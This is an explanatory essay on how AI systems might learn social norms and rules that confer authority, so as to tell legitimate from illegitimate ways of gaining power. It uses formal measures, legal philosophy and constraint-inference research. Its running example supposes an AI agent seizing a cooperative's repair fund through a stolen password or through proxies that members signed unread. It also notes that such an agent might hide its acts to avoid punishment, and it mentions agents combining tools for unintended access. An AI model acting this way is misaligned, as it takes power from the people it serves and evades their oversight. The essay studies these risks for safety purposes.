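# Learning social norms and institutional rules from human behavior to tell legitimate from illegitimate power

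## Why an AI system would need to learn which ways of gaining power are legitimate

In AI safety research, power usually means the ability to achieve many different goals. Money, access to computer systems and authority over other people are all forms of power in this sense, because they help with almost any goal. Researchers have long worried that capable AI systems will tend to gather power whatever goal their developers give them. But people also gather power, often in ways that others accept, such as winning elections, taking promotions and signing contracts. An AI system will need some power to do useful work, so forbidding it to gain any would rule out much of that work. The system therefore needs to distinguish the ways of gaining power that people accept from those they condemn. One proposal is that it learn the difference by observing what people do, what they punish, and the state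 in which they have left the world.

Suppose a housing cooperative of 40 flats employs an AI agent to keep its accounts, while the treasurer controls its 200,000-euro repair fund. The agent could gain control of that fund in several ways. The members could vote to give it control at their annual meeting, or the treasurer could delegate the job. The agent could find the treasurer's banking password on the shared drive and use it. Or it could send members proxy forms, which let someone else cast their votes, along with the routine paperwork. If 25 members signed without reading, the agent could vote itself into control. Most people would accept the vote, check whether the bylaws allowed the delegation, and consider using the password theft. The proxies would probably make them uneasy even if every form was valid.

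### What a measure of power leaves out

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals into a formula. They draw a reward function $R$ at random (a reward function is a numerical statement of how good each situation or action is, which an agent tries to maximize), work out the most reward the agent could collect from its present state $s$, and average over many such draws:

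$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is that best attainable total, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in the present state. Suppose control of the fund lets the agent move it at once to any of nine final uses, and each use gets an independent random score between 0 and 1. The best of nine such scores averages 9/10, so control of the fund has a power of 0.9, while an agent with only one possible future has 0.5. The power is 0.9 whether the agent gained control through the vote, the delegation, the theft of the password or the collection of proxies, because the formula depends only on the state the agent has reached and what it can reach from there. Including the route in the description of the state doesn't change the result, because it relabels the nine uses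 without changing how many there are.

Other formal measures of power also score a state by what can follow from it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two. Empowerment is the amount of influence, in bits, that an agent's actions can have on future states. Individual power combines the probabilities that a person would attain each goal on a list if they pursued it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) has the AI system protect the power of the people near it rather than its own, but its metrics still depend on how many goals a person can attain.

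Different ways of gaining control of the fund have different consequences, and a measure of power would reflect that. For instance, members who vote the agent in can later vote it out. But the measure reflects how secure the agent's control is, not how the agent gained it. A theft that the members would discover and reverse within a week scores lower than an honest five-year mandate, so a system that simply minimized its own power would prefer the theft. People who test AI models for power-seeking therefore have to specify which power is legitimate themselves. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), for example, does not count privileges that the task legitimately requires.

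### Norms, sanctions and two senses of legitimacy

The formula doesn't refer to the cooperative's norms. A norm is a classification of behavior as acceptable or unacceptable that a group shares and backs with sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026), which tests whether AI agents can learn a community's unwritten rules, bases its simulated communities on a similar definition and separates what is possible from what is permitted. In the simulation, a forbidden move always works, but a public penalty follows. Similarly, the bank will accept the password from anyone, so an agent that learned only from what its environment lets it do would conclude that it was allowed to use the fund.

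A sanction is any cost a group imposes for unacceptable behavior, from disapproval or exclusion to legal punishment. In the cooperative, it might be a lawsuit, or neighbors going quiet when a former board member walks into the laundry room. Much sanctioning is informal, like the neighbors' silence. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) list silence, avoidance, displays of disapproval, withdrawn cooperation and exclusion in *Reading the Room*, and point out that such signals often don't show which rule the person broke.

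Legitimacy has a descriptive and a normative sense, and power can easily be legitimate in one sense but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when the people under it hold certain beliefs about it. Power is descriptively legitimate when a group accepts its holder as entitled to it, and normatively legitimate when the holder is justified in having it, whatever the group believes. Philosophers developed both ideas for states, but they also apply fairly well to a repair fund. Suppose the members learn that the agent now runs the fund, see that the proxy forms are in order, and don't mind. The agent has descriptive legitimacy, but its normative legitimacy is doubtful because hardly anyone knowingly agreed to the arrangement. If instead the treasurer delegates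 the job for good reasons and within her authority, and the members are furious, the agent may well be justified in controlling the fund even though they don't accept it.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which uses "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense, argues that a system can improve outcomes and still be illegitimate if the people subject to it do not regard its rule as rightful. An agent that took the password and got the roof mended at half the price would be illegitimate in this way. This matters for learning because a system that watches people mainly gets evidence of what they accept, and philosophers dispute whether acceptance can justify power at all.

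### Learning what not to do

In early 2019, Rohin Shah, then an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, proposed that AI systems should infer and follow human norms, in a post called *Following human norms* that he also summarized in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah divided the problem of learning human values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He argued that ordinary AI research will keep making progress on what to do, because that makes systems useful, but that catastrophes come from systems that do not know what not to do. He suggested that systems learn what not to do, whereas other researchers had tried to define it in advance, for instance with a penalty on large side effects.

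The hope is that this would be enough to avoid catastrophe even if nobody ever works out human values in full. Humans would stay in charge and use AI systems as tools for making better decisions and better technology. In the cooperative, an agent of this kind might not know whether the members would rather have new lifts or better insulation, and it might recommend the wrong one. That would be a nuisance, but the members could overrule it at the next meeting because the agent had left the fund and the voting alone. The argument depends on two claims: that mistakes about what people want are mostly survivable as long as people keep the means to correct them, and that norms about taking power protect those means.

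Shah expects norms to be easier to learn than values, mainly because humans learn norms all the time. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, whereas adults struggle to say what their own values are, or whether they have any definite enough to write down. Research on learning norms is also easier to start. People can name many norms they follow, so researchers can check whether a system follows them too, and there is already research on "ad hoc teamwork", in which an agent has to join a team it has never practiced with. People also already use norms to restrain one another. Someone who hires a bookkeeper relies on a system of norms that everyone is expected to follow, without first checking that the bookkeeper shares their values.

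Shah compares norm-following only with ambitious value learning, which would have to capture human values well enough for a system to pursue them unsupervised. He does not claim that norms are easier than other approaches to safety. He also lists pitfalls, chiefly that powerful AI may change the world faster than norms can adapt. The human ability to learn norms seems good evidence that the problem can be solved, but weaker evidence that the same solution will be easy for machines, since children start with many abilities that help them learn norms.

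### Why every instruction depends on unwritten norms

Shah drew on work in law and economics that explains why the cooperative cannot just write its norms down and hand them to the agent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) begins with the old problem of getting someone who works for you to do what you want. The ideal tool would be a complete contract, which fixes a reward for every action in every possible circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people do not foresee everything, thinking through and drafting all the clauses costs more than it is worth, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even an order for peas at a fixed price on a fixed day, which looks complete, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

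Designers of reward functions run into the same limits. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle through the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable, like gaps in contracts.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase of water is later put in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A person paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, would walk around the vase. Her contract also has implied terms, and she can work out what they are. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad name with other employers, or feel ashamed. People call this common sense, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield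 describe more specifically as knowing which actions the community will punish. When the answer is unclear, she can turn to what they call classification institutions, such as courts, which give a group a shared answer about which behavior is punishable.

The password in the shared folder is like the vase, because the agent's instructions don't mention it. They cover bills and late charges, but not what to do with a password that someone carelessly left in a file. A human bookkeeper who found it would tell the treasurer to move it. The proxies are a harder case because the cooperative has written rules about them and the agent complies with those rules. The bylaws allow proxies and don't require members to read the form. There is an implied term that a proxy should reflect what the member wants, and an agent that followed only the text would miss it.

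Adding clauses about passwords and proxies would not help the cooperative much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends on the setting. If a robot is carrying boxes of equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares whether it breaks a vase on the way, unless the patients hold the vase sacred. If a pipe bursts at two in the morning, the treasurer is unreachable and the plumber wants a deposit, many members would forgive a bookkeeper who used the password and told everyone at breakfast. The building next door might dismiss a bookkeeper for the same act. Wynn and colleagues add that norms cover almost every kind of behavior and can change within a single interaction, too fast for knowledge from a model's training to keep up. On this view, an AI system needs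 the human ability to read whatever norms are in force.

Learning which ways of gaining power are legitimate differs from learning what individuals prefer. Suppose 30 of the 40 households would be happy for the agent to run the repair fund. A system that added up preferences might take that as permission to use the password. But the same 30 households could all condemn the agent for taking control that way, because the cooperative classifies it as theft however they would have voted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that norms emerge from the interaction of many people and do not reduce to preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each AI system should meet normative standards appropriate to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects. This suits the cooperative well, because a bookkeeper and a treasurer have different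 powers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives a reason for urgency: agents that take over roles from people may strain and eventually break the norms and institutions that people maintain.

The comparison with a human employee is weakest on sanctions, because the box carrier has a job and a reputation to lose and the robot has neither. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that external penalties are hard to carry over to machines. They suggest copying guilt instead, by having the system count it as a loss whenever it predicts that a community would judge an action wrongful. An agent that avoids what people *would* condemn if they knew of it will leave the proxies alone, but one that avoids only what people *will in fact* punish has a reason to hide what it does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use both wordings, and only the first is safe for a system that can conceal its actions. Their thesis,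 which they offer as a conjecture, is that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on norms from outside the reward function. Shah claims instead that following norms may be enough to prevent catastrophe, whether or not it is necessary for anything more.

### Where the evidence would come from

If the agent has to infer the cooperative's norms, its most plentiful source is how people there behave. For example, every treasurer for eleven years might have taken any repair above 5,000 euros to a general meeting, although the bank would have paid without one. According to Li and colleagues, compliant behavior like this can narrow down which norms might be in force, though several may remain. The treasurers may have been obeying a rule or just being cautious.

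The state of the world is also evidence of norms, even for a new agent that has not watched anyone. In Shah's example, a visitor who sees a clean carpet can infer a norm against walking on it in muddy shoes. In the cooperative, the password has been in the shared folder for years, and any board member could have opened the file. The fund is still full, so people have evidently been leaving the money alone.

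Sanctions are more direct evidence, because they mark a particular act the group rejects. If a board member once went door to door collecting signatures on proxy forms and the others removed him from the board for it, the agent learns something about proxies that it could not learn from seeing bank balances left untouched, however often. Such episodes may be rare, however, in a building where people mostly behave well.

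## What has to be learned: prohibitions, permissions and rules that confer authority

If the agent had a complete list of everything that people in the cooperative condemn, it would know to leave the password alone, but it still could not tell whether a vote had put it in charge of the repair fund. Say the bylaws require 20 of the 40 households at a meeting before it can decide anything, and only 14 turn up, all of whom vote for the agent. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the agent doesn't control the fund because too few households were there to make the decision. To recognize this, the agent has to know the quorum rule, which sets a condition for a valid vote rather than forbidding anything.

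### Rules that impose duties and rules that confer powers

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that legal theory had gone wrong by overlooking rules that confer authority. In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued against the idea that all law consists of orders backed by threats. Criminal law fits that idea fairly well, since it imposes duties on people regardless of their wishes and punishes those who fail in them. But the law of wills, contracts and marriages mostly gives people a way to change their legal position if they want to, rather than ordering them to do anything. Hart called these rules power-conferring, and they determine how someone validly acquires or uses an authority. England's Wills Act of 1837, for instance, requires two witnesses. Writing a will without them is not an offense, but the will has no legal effect.

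Public offices also depend on rules of this kind. English county courts could once hear claims to recover land only if the land's official annual value was 100 pounds or less. A judge who heard a claim above that limit committed no offense, but a higher court could quash the order even if the judge had got the law and the facts right. The order stood until it was quashed, so an act done without authority can look valid for a long time. If the secretary records the vote of the 14 households as carried, the bank may accept the agent's instructions for years before somebody reads the minutes.

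Suppose the treasurer signs a letter giving the agent control of the fund, but the bylaws let only a members' meeting do that. The letter is void. The secretary tells her that a meeting has to decide and puts the matter on the agenda, and nobody punishes her. A learner that looked only for punishment might conclude that such letters are an accepted way to gain control of money.

Hart rejected the idea that legal invalidity is a punishment, and his reasons also count against rescuing this learner by treating the letter's failure as a mild one. A criminal rule is meant to stop certain conduct, and we can imagine the rule without its penalty. But if wills without witnesses were valid, there would be no rule requiring witnesses, just as football would have no scoring rule if missed shots counted as goals. Similarly, the law doesn't enforce promises that lack the legal form of a contract, but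 it isn't meant to stop people from making them.

The learner has a better defense in the view of the legal theorist Hans Kelsen that every genuine law directs officials to apply a sanction under certain conditions. The rule about witnesses is one of those conditions. If a will has two witnesses and the executor refuses to pay what it promises, officials must act against the executor. Hart replied that this is like treating the rules of cricket as instructions to the scorer, when the players use them to play. But a learner doesn't need to describe the rules as the players would, and with enough lawsuits against executors it could probably work out that wills need two witnesses. It would, however, need many disputes in which someone relied on a defective document and someone else resisted, and a building of 40 flats may not produce one in a generation.

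### How one act comes to count as another

Constitutive rules create new kinds of acts and facts. The philosopher John Searle gave them the general form "X counts as Y in context C". *Governing Governance* (2017), which applies Searle's idea to systems of software agents, uses money as an example. A piece of paper with the right markings counts as ten euros, and whoever holds it can buy things with it. Roversi defends constitutive rules but denies that they need a "counts as" structure. In Roversi's view, what matters is that they make new activities possible.

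In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned the idea into a formal account of institutional power, meaning the authority to change someone's rights, duties or status by acting in a recognized way. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, give its central formula:

$$E_iA \Rightarrow_s E_iB$$

Here $E_iA$ means that agent $i$ brings about $A$, and the arrow means "counts, in institution $s$, as". If $A$ is a raised hand and $B$ is a bid, the formula means that when $i$ raises a hand at this auction, $i$ has made a bid. The subscript $i$ matters because the same act by someone else may not count. In an example from *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, 2006), banging a wooden mallet on the table closes a meeting only if the chair does it.

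Real cases can be just as hard to tell apart by looking. The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper, explains that a wedding in a chapel of the Society of St. Pius X, a breakaway traditionalist group, may look thoroughly Catholic to an outsider. The Church would generally regard it as invalid, because the group's priests have no authority to celebrate Catholic weddings and cannot pass that authority on. In 2017 Pope Francis made it possible to hold valid weddings in these chapels by encouraging bishops to delegate a priest to witness the couple's consent. The couple's part in the ceremony could stay much the same, while its validity would depend on a bishop's decision that nobody in the chapel had to see.

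The "counts as" link also has exceptions. Governatori and Rotolo note that a raised hand may not count as a bid if the person is also scratching his head. They add that one institutional act can count as another, as when a contract that one person signs in another's name binds the other person. Proxies work the same way, so a vote the agent casts with a member's form counts as the member's own. The agent can't tell by examining the form whether the vote still counts if the member signed without reading, because that depends on the rule's exceptions.

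### Ability, permission and authority

Artikis and colleagues separate what agents can physically do, what they have the institutional power to do and what they are permitted to do, and they treat sanctions separately again. They find no fixed relation between power and permission. Some groups permit people to do whatever they have the power to do, while others find it useful to leave someone with a power but forbid its use. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes a programming language for writing norms, with the same separation built in. For example, if the board tells the treasurer to sign no more contracts this year and she signs one anyway, she has disobeyed the board, but the cooperative may still owe the builder.

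The four ways of gaining control of the repair fund show why the separation matters. Suppose that under the bylaws only a members' meeting can hand over control, and members can vote by proxy.

| Way of gaining control | Ability | Permission | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members vote for the agent, with at least 20 households present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The treasurer signs control over to the agent | Yes, she can sign and share her login | Nothing forbids the letter | No, only a meeting can hand over control |
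| The agent uses the treasurer's password | Yes | No | No |
| The agent votes itself in with 25 proxies that members signed unread | Yes | The bylaws allow it, but members would probably object | Yes on paper, unless unread forms are an exception |

The ability column is the same in every row, and the formula of Turner and colleagues measures only ability. A list of forbidden acts would help only with the permission column. It would flag the password and perhaps the proxies, but would not distinguish the treasurer's letter from the members' vote. The treasurer does nothing wrong by writing the letter, but it has no effect. The proxies may be effective even if they are objectionable. If the bylaws let the treasurer delegate control, her letter would be valid, though an onlooker would see her do the same thing.

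### When ability and authority come apart

*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) models mismatches between ability and authority in systems of AI agents. It cites a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the Hugging Face platform as a sign of the danger that agents permitted to use tools for a task may combine them to gain access the designers never intended. It also notes that most software frameworks for norms still focus on duties and permissions, neglecting authority.

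The model has two layers. The first uses a Petri net to track what each agent can do. A Petri net is a diagram in which an action becomes possible when the tokens it needs are in place, and taking the action removes some tokens and may add others. The second layer is a list of the authorities and duties that each agent currently has. Actions add or remove items on this list according to fixed rules.

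In an example from Marino and colleagues, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell, and a creditor may seize the goods if the broker goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy ends the broker's authority to sell, but a broker whom the owner has already told to sell still can, because the goods are still in the shop. Marino and colleagues call this an illegitimate ability. The broker can also have a power or a duty without the ability to act on it. After an ordinary sale, the broker still has the authority to sell the goods even though they are gone, which they call an ungrounded power. If the creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell, the broker has an ungrounded duty, one that nobody could carry out.

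Marino and colleagues then prove a result about repairs, assuming that a repair may remove abilities, authorities or duties but not add any. In their model, rules never stop anyone from acting, so removing an illegitimate ability requires changing what the broker can do. An ungrounded power or duty needs only a rule that cancels it. A designer could also deal with an illegitimate ability by granting the missing authority, but they require an independent reason for that, since it may just make a design fault official. This seems right for the cooperative. A bylaw against using the treasurer's password would leave the agent able to use it, so the treasurer should change the password and delete the file. It would be a mistake for the members to authorize the agent to use the password merely because it already can.

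Marino and colleagues' "formal institutional legitimacy" requires only that an authority cover every act an agent can currently do. Their model has no separate category for permission, so if the diagram included reading the noticeboard, an agent would need an authority even for that. The model also leaves open whether a sale by the bankrupt broker would transfer the goods. Its designers write the rules in, whereas the cooperative's agent has to learn them.

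### How people settle what is valid

To find out who has authority, the agent would have to trace each authority to its source. Hart gives an example in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a later chapter of his book. A by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid because a minister's order gave the council power to make it. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister that power, and the statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The chain ends there because no further rule makes this last rule valid. Hart called it a rule of recognition, the rule by which officials identify valid law, and it exists only because courts, officials and others actually use it. In the cooperative, the chain might run from the agent's login to a resolution, then to the bylaws, then to the statute on cooperatives.

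An outsider can therefore learn that a rule of recognition exists by watching how people decide what the law is, but it has to watch the right people. Hart thought that ordinary citizens need only obey the law, for whatever reason, and that many have no clear idea what makes it valid. Officials have to treat the rule of recognition as a shared standard and criticize colleagues who depart from it. Most residents could probably tell the agent little about why a meeting's minutes matter. It would learn more from the secretary who counts households at the door, or the bank clerk who won't change the account without signed minutes. *Power-Conferring Laws and the Rule of Recognition* adds that the rule of recognition gives officials authority as well as duties. Similarly, the secretary has both the duty to check the numbers and the authority to do it.

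Watching whom people obey is a poor substitute for learning the rules that confer authority. In *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart imagines a king, Rex, whose subjects have obeyed him for years and who dies leaving a son. Their obedience to the father does not show that the son has any right to give orders, or even that people will obey him. Yet in an ordinary monarchy the son's first order is law before anyone has obeyed it, because people already accept a rule about succession. A new treasurer likewise has authority on her first morning, as does an AI agent that the members have just voted in. A learner that waited for a record of obedience would underestimate their authority and overestimate that of a former treasurer whose login still worked.

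### What an outside observer can detect

People also obey those who have no authority. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart considers a gunman who orders a victim to hand over his money. We would say that the victim was obliged to obey, but not that he had an obligation to. Whether he was obliged depends mostly on what he believed and feared. Whether someone has an obligation does not depend on fear, or even on the chance of punishment. Someone who has bribed the police and the court may be certain to escape punishment for avoiding military service and still have an obligation to report for it. Saying so would be a contradiction if "he has an obligation" just meant "he will probably suffer if he disobeys".

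Hart explained the difference by what he called the internal point of view. People take this view of a rule when they accept it as a standard for their own and other people's conduct. They think breaking the rule is a good reason for criticism, and usually admit the criticism is fair when they break it themselves. Hart contrasted them with an observer who records only what people do and what happens to those who deviate. The observer might notice that traffic usually stops when a light turns red, much as clouds usually mean rain. He could predict people's reactions well enough to live among them without trouble, but he would not understand that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

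Much of the internal point of view is observable. Hart denied that it consists of feelings of compulsion. It shows when people criticize others, demand that they conform, and admit that such criticism is justified. From this evidence, an observer can report that a group accepts a rule without accepting it himself. He could also tell the gunman from the treasurer by what happens when someone refuses to pay. Neighbors would probably sympathize with a resident who refused the gunman, and criticize one who refused to pay the treasurer his share of the roof. The same kind of evidence would help with the treasurer's void letter. An agent that understood the secretary when she told the treasurer that the matter has to go to a meeting would learn who can hand over the fund, even though the remark isn't a punishment.

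It would still be hard to tell whether people accept a rule. A resident who follows it out of fear or inertia may behave just like one who accepts it, and frightened people can join in criticism they don't believe. Hart allowed that in an extreme case only the officials might accept the rules while everyone else merely obeyed. He also thought there was no definite number of people who must accept a rule before the group can be said to have it.

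An agent could detect all of this correctly and still not accept the rules itself. It could be like the "bad man" Hart mentions, who wants to know the law only to avoid its penalties.

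## Inferring rules from what people do and avoid

The treasurers take every repair above 5,000 euros to a general meeting, which could reflect a rule or mere caution. An agent that can read the minutes and bank statements could treat them as demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions from which a learner infers goals or rules. Both explanations fit the record, but they have different implications for what a treasurer in a hurry would do and for what the agent may do if it ever handles the fund.

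### Inferring goals from choices

The usual way to learn from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward function that best explains observed behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a lot of reward. But a great many reward functions can explain the same behavior. For instance, a reward function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with anything a person does, because no action is better than any other.

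Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a common remedy that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It models a person as someone who chooses better options exponentially more often:

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here $\xi$ is a path, meaning a course of action from start to finish, and $R(\xi)$ is the total reward it earns. $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all the paths the person could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the best path. At zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best path. With $\beta=1$, a path worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. People in this model make mistakes, but the more reward a mistake would lose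 them, the less likely they are to make it.

### Why a rule differs from a large penalty

A learner could represent the cooperative's rule in the reward function, by inferring that a treasurer who pays alone loses some number of points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this goes wrong. A shortcut earns 10 and a detour earns 9, yet the expert always takes the detour. Any penalty above 1 on the shortcut would explain that choice. Suppose the learner infers a penalty of 1.5. If the detour's reward later drops to 8, the learner takes the shortcut, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. A learner that had inferred that the shortcut was off limits would still take the detour.

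A learner can infer from behavior only that the penalty for breaking a rule outweighed the temptations people actually faced. If the treasurers have never paid a 6,000-euro bill without a meeting, even when it would have been convenient, the learner may conclude that the penalty is slightly larger than the value of that convenience. An agent that adopted this penalty would have no reason to follow the rule when breaking it would bring control of all 200,000 euros.

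Strict rules have trouble with emergencies, such as the burst pipe at two in the morning. But members who would forgive a bookkeeper for using the password that night probably think the rule has an exception for emergencies, not that anyone may use the password whenever the benefit is large enough.

### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that reward depends only on the current situation and the next action, but many norms depend on what happened earlier. For example, a treasurer may pay a builder today only if a meeting approved the repair last month, yet the invoice and the bank balance look the same either way. Likewise, an agent could have the same access whether it won a vote or stole a password, and the two cases differ only in how it got that access.

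Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a world with three states and prove that no reward function on those states can capture its norms. Each time the agent passes through the middle state, the norms require it to go right if it came from the left and left if it came from the right. But for any reward function on the three states, at least one optimal policy takes the same action every time the agent reaches the middle, and an agent following that policy breaks the norms half the time.

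A year later, the same researchers ran a more realistic test in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018). They imagined a robot that should care for a patient if and only if the patient's latest signal was consent. The patient signals only occasionally, and the robot's description of the present includes a signal only at the moment the patient gives it. A demonstrator that knew the norm produced 30 recordings of 30 steps each. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program then inferred a reward function from these recordings and acted on it. In each of 500 trials, the program erred on 30 to 70 percent of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care the patient wanted.

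Kasenberg and colleagues prefer norm inference, which searches for an explicit statement of the norm in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "at some future time" and "until". The patient's norm is roughly "always give care after the patient consents, until the patient withdraws consent, and then give none until the patient consents again". The search favors short statements that the demonstrators violate much less than a randomly acting agent would, so a statement that random behavior would satisfy anyway gets little credit. The program measures violations by counting how many moments it would have to delete from the record to make the statement true, giving later moments less weight.

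Designers could add the patient's latest wish to the robot's description of the present, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers can't know in advance which parts of history matter, and that knowing this is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording the entire history wouldn't help their learner either, because no situation would ever repeat. The reply seems right for a learner with a fixed, short description of the world, but it is weaker for systems that keep a long record of events and learn what to look for in it. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks with memory might do this, though the result would be harder to inspect.

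The experiment was also one-sided, because it showed inverse reinforcement learning failing at a task it could not represent but did not show norm inference succeeding at the same task. Kasenberg and colleagues say their program could find the consent norm in principle but would take a long time. They did test norm inference on a demonstrator that had no norms and pursued random rewards on a 4-by-4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that followed the inferred "norms" earned nearly as much as the demonstrator.

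### Finding the rule that explains the paths nobody took

Scobee and Sastry infer rules by asking which prohibition would make the observed behavior least surprising. Their method starts with a model of everything the person could do and a reward function that the learner already knows. For a treasurer, the reward might be getting repairs done quickly and cheaply. The learner works out how often an unconstrained person would take each path. It then supposes that some set $C$ of situations or actions is forbidden, strikes out every path that includes one of them, and recalculates the probabilities of the rest:

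$$P_C(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ for allowed paths, and } 0 \text{ for the others}$$

$Z(C)$ now adds up only the allowed paths. Excluding paths makes it smaller, so every remaining path becomes more probable. The best $C$ therefore excludes as much probability as possible without excluding any path that somebody took.

Suppose that paying the builder directly is a shortcut worth 5 to a treasurer, that calling a meeting first is the long way and worth 3, and that there are no other options. With $\beta=1$, an unconstrained treasurer takes the long way with probability $e^3/(e^5+e^3)$, or 0.12. Three such choices in a row have a probability of only 0.0017. If a rule forbids the shortcut, the long way is the only path left and the probability is 1. The record is then about 590 times as likely with the rule as without it. The result changes a lot with the value of the shortcut:

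| Value of the shortcut (long way worth 3) | Chance of the long way, once | Three times in a row | How many times likelier the record is with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.0017 | About 590 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.68 | About 1.5 |

An agent can infer a rule from what people avoid only if they were tempted to break it. If no resident of a housing cooperative has ever tried to control its fund by kidnapping the treasurer, the agent learns almost nothing about the cooperative's norms, since hardly anyone would want to do that.

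Picking the $C$ with the best fit would forbid everything nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry instead have the learner consider small prohibitions, each on a single state, action or feature of the environment, and add them one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. This greedy procedure always removes at least about 63 percent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove. The learner stops when another prohibition would hardly improve the match between predicted and recorded behavior.

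They tried this on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations of agents traveling from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The learner found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Hardly any agent heading to the bottom right would have made that move even if it were allowed, so its absence was weak evidence of a ban. They also learned a reward function from people walking across a space, then recorded 16 volunteers crossing the same space with an obstacle on the floor. The learner detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three squares elsewhere.

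The method does not distinguish norms from obstacles. Scobee and Sastry count anything prohibited or infeasible as a constraint, so a speed limit and the limits of a car's engine both qualify. A learner of this kind could tell that treasurers never pay large bills alone, but not whether the bylaws forbid it or the bank's software prevents it.

The inference also depends heavily on the assumption that the reward is known. Years of leaving a building's repair fund untouched are strong evidence of a rule if the learner thinks everyone in the building wants the money, but weak evidence if the residents are comfortable and have no use for it. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and rules can explain the same demonstrations, and that researchers usually get around this by taking the reward as given. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using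 Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), a more recent robotics paper, still does so.

Scobee and Sastry's method also requires that no demonstrator ever break the rule. If a single treasurer had once paid a large bill alone, the learner would not find the rule. Widespread misconduct is worse. Arnold and colleagues describe a shop where a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the customer, and where a shoplifter who gets caught suffers a penalty of 100. Stealing is then better for the customer than buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 percent, and an agent that learned by watching such customers would learn to steal.

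### One rule for people with different goals

If all the demonstrators want the same thing, a learner can easily mistake their habits for rules. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that earlier methods often forbade everything the expert did not do. To avoid this, they use demonstrations from experts doing different tasks in the same place. Someone making toast and someone washing up take different routes around a kitchen, but neither breaks the plates. The learner looks for a single constraint that explains what all the experts passed up, given each one's goal. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already inferred shared constraints by generating more efficient paths that the demonstrators could have taken and treating them as unsafe.

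Seeing a variety of experts helps a learner infer the right rule but doesn't guarantee it. If two possible rules differ only in situations that no expert enters, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which one is right. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can identify the constraint exactly if it sees enough sufficiently different experts, but it needs as many experts as there are combinations of situation and action. A tiny world with 100 situations and 4 actions would require 400 experts.

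Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that ordinary people reason in a similar way. Desires vary from person to person, whereas a norm constrains everyone in the same setting. Suppose one treasurer in three enjoys meetings. A single treasurer's habit of calling them is then weak evidence of a rule. But the chance that six treasurers in a row all enjoy meetings is only 1 in 729, so if all six call them, a shared rule becomes a much better explanation. A shared motive could also explain the pattern. For example, all six might have called meetings without any rule because they feared that members would blame them for a bad repair.

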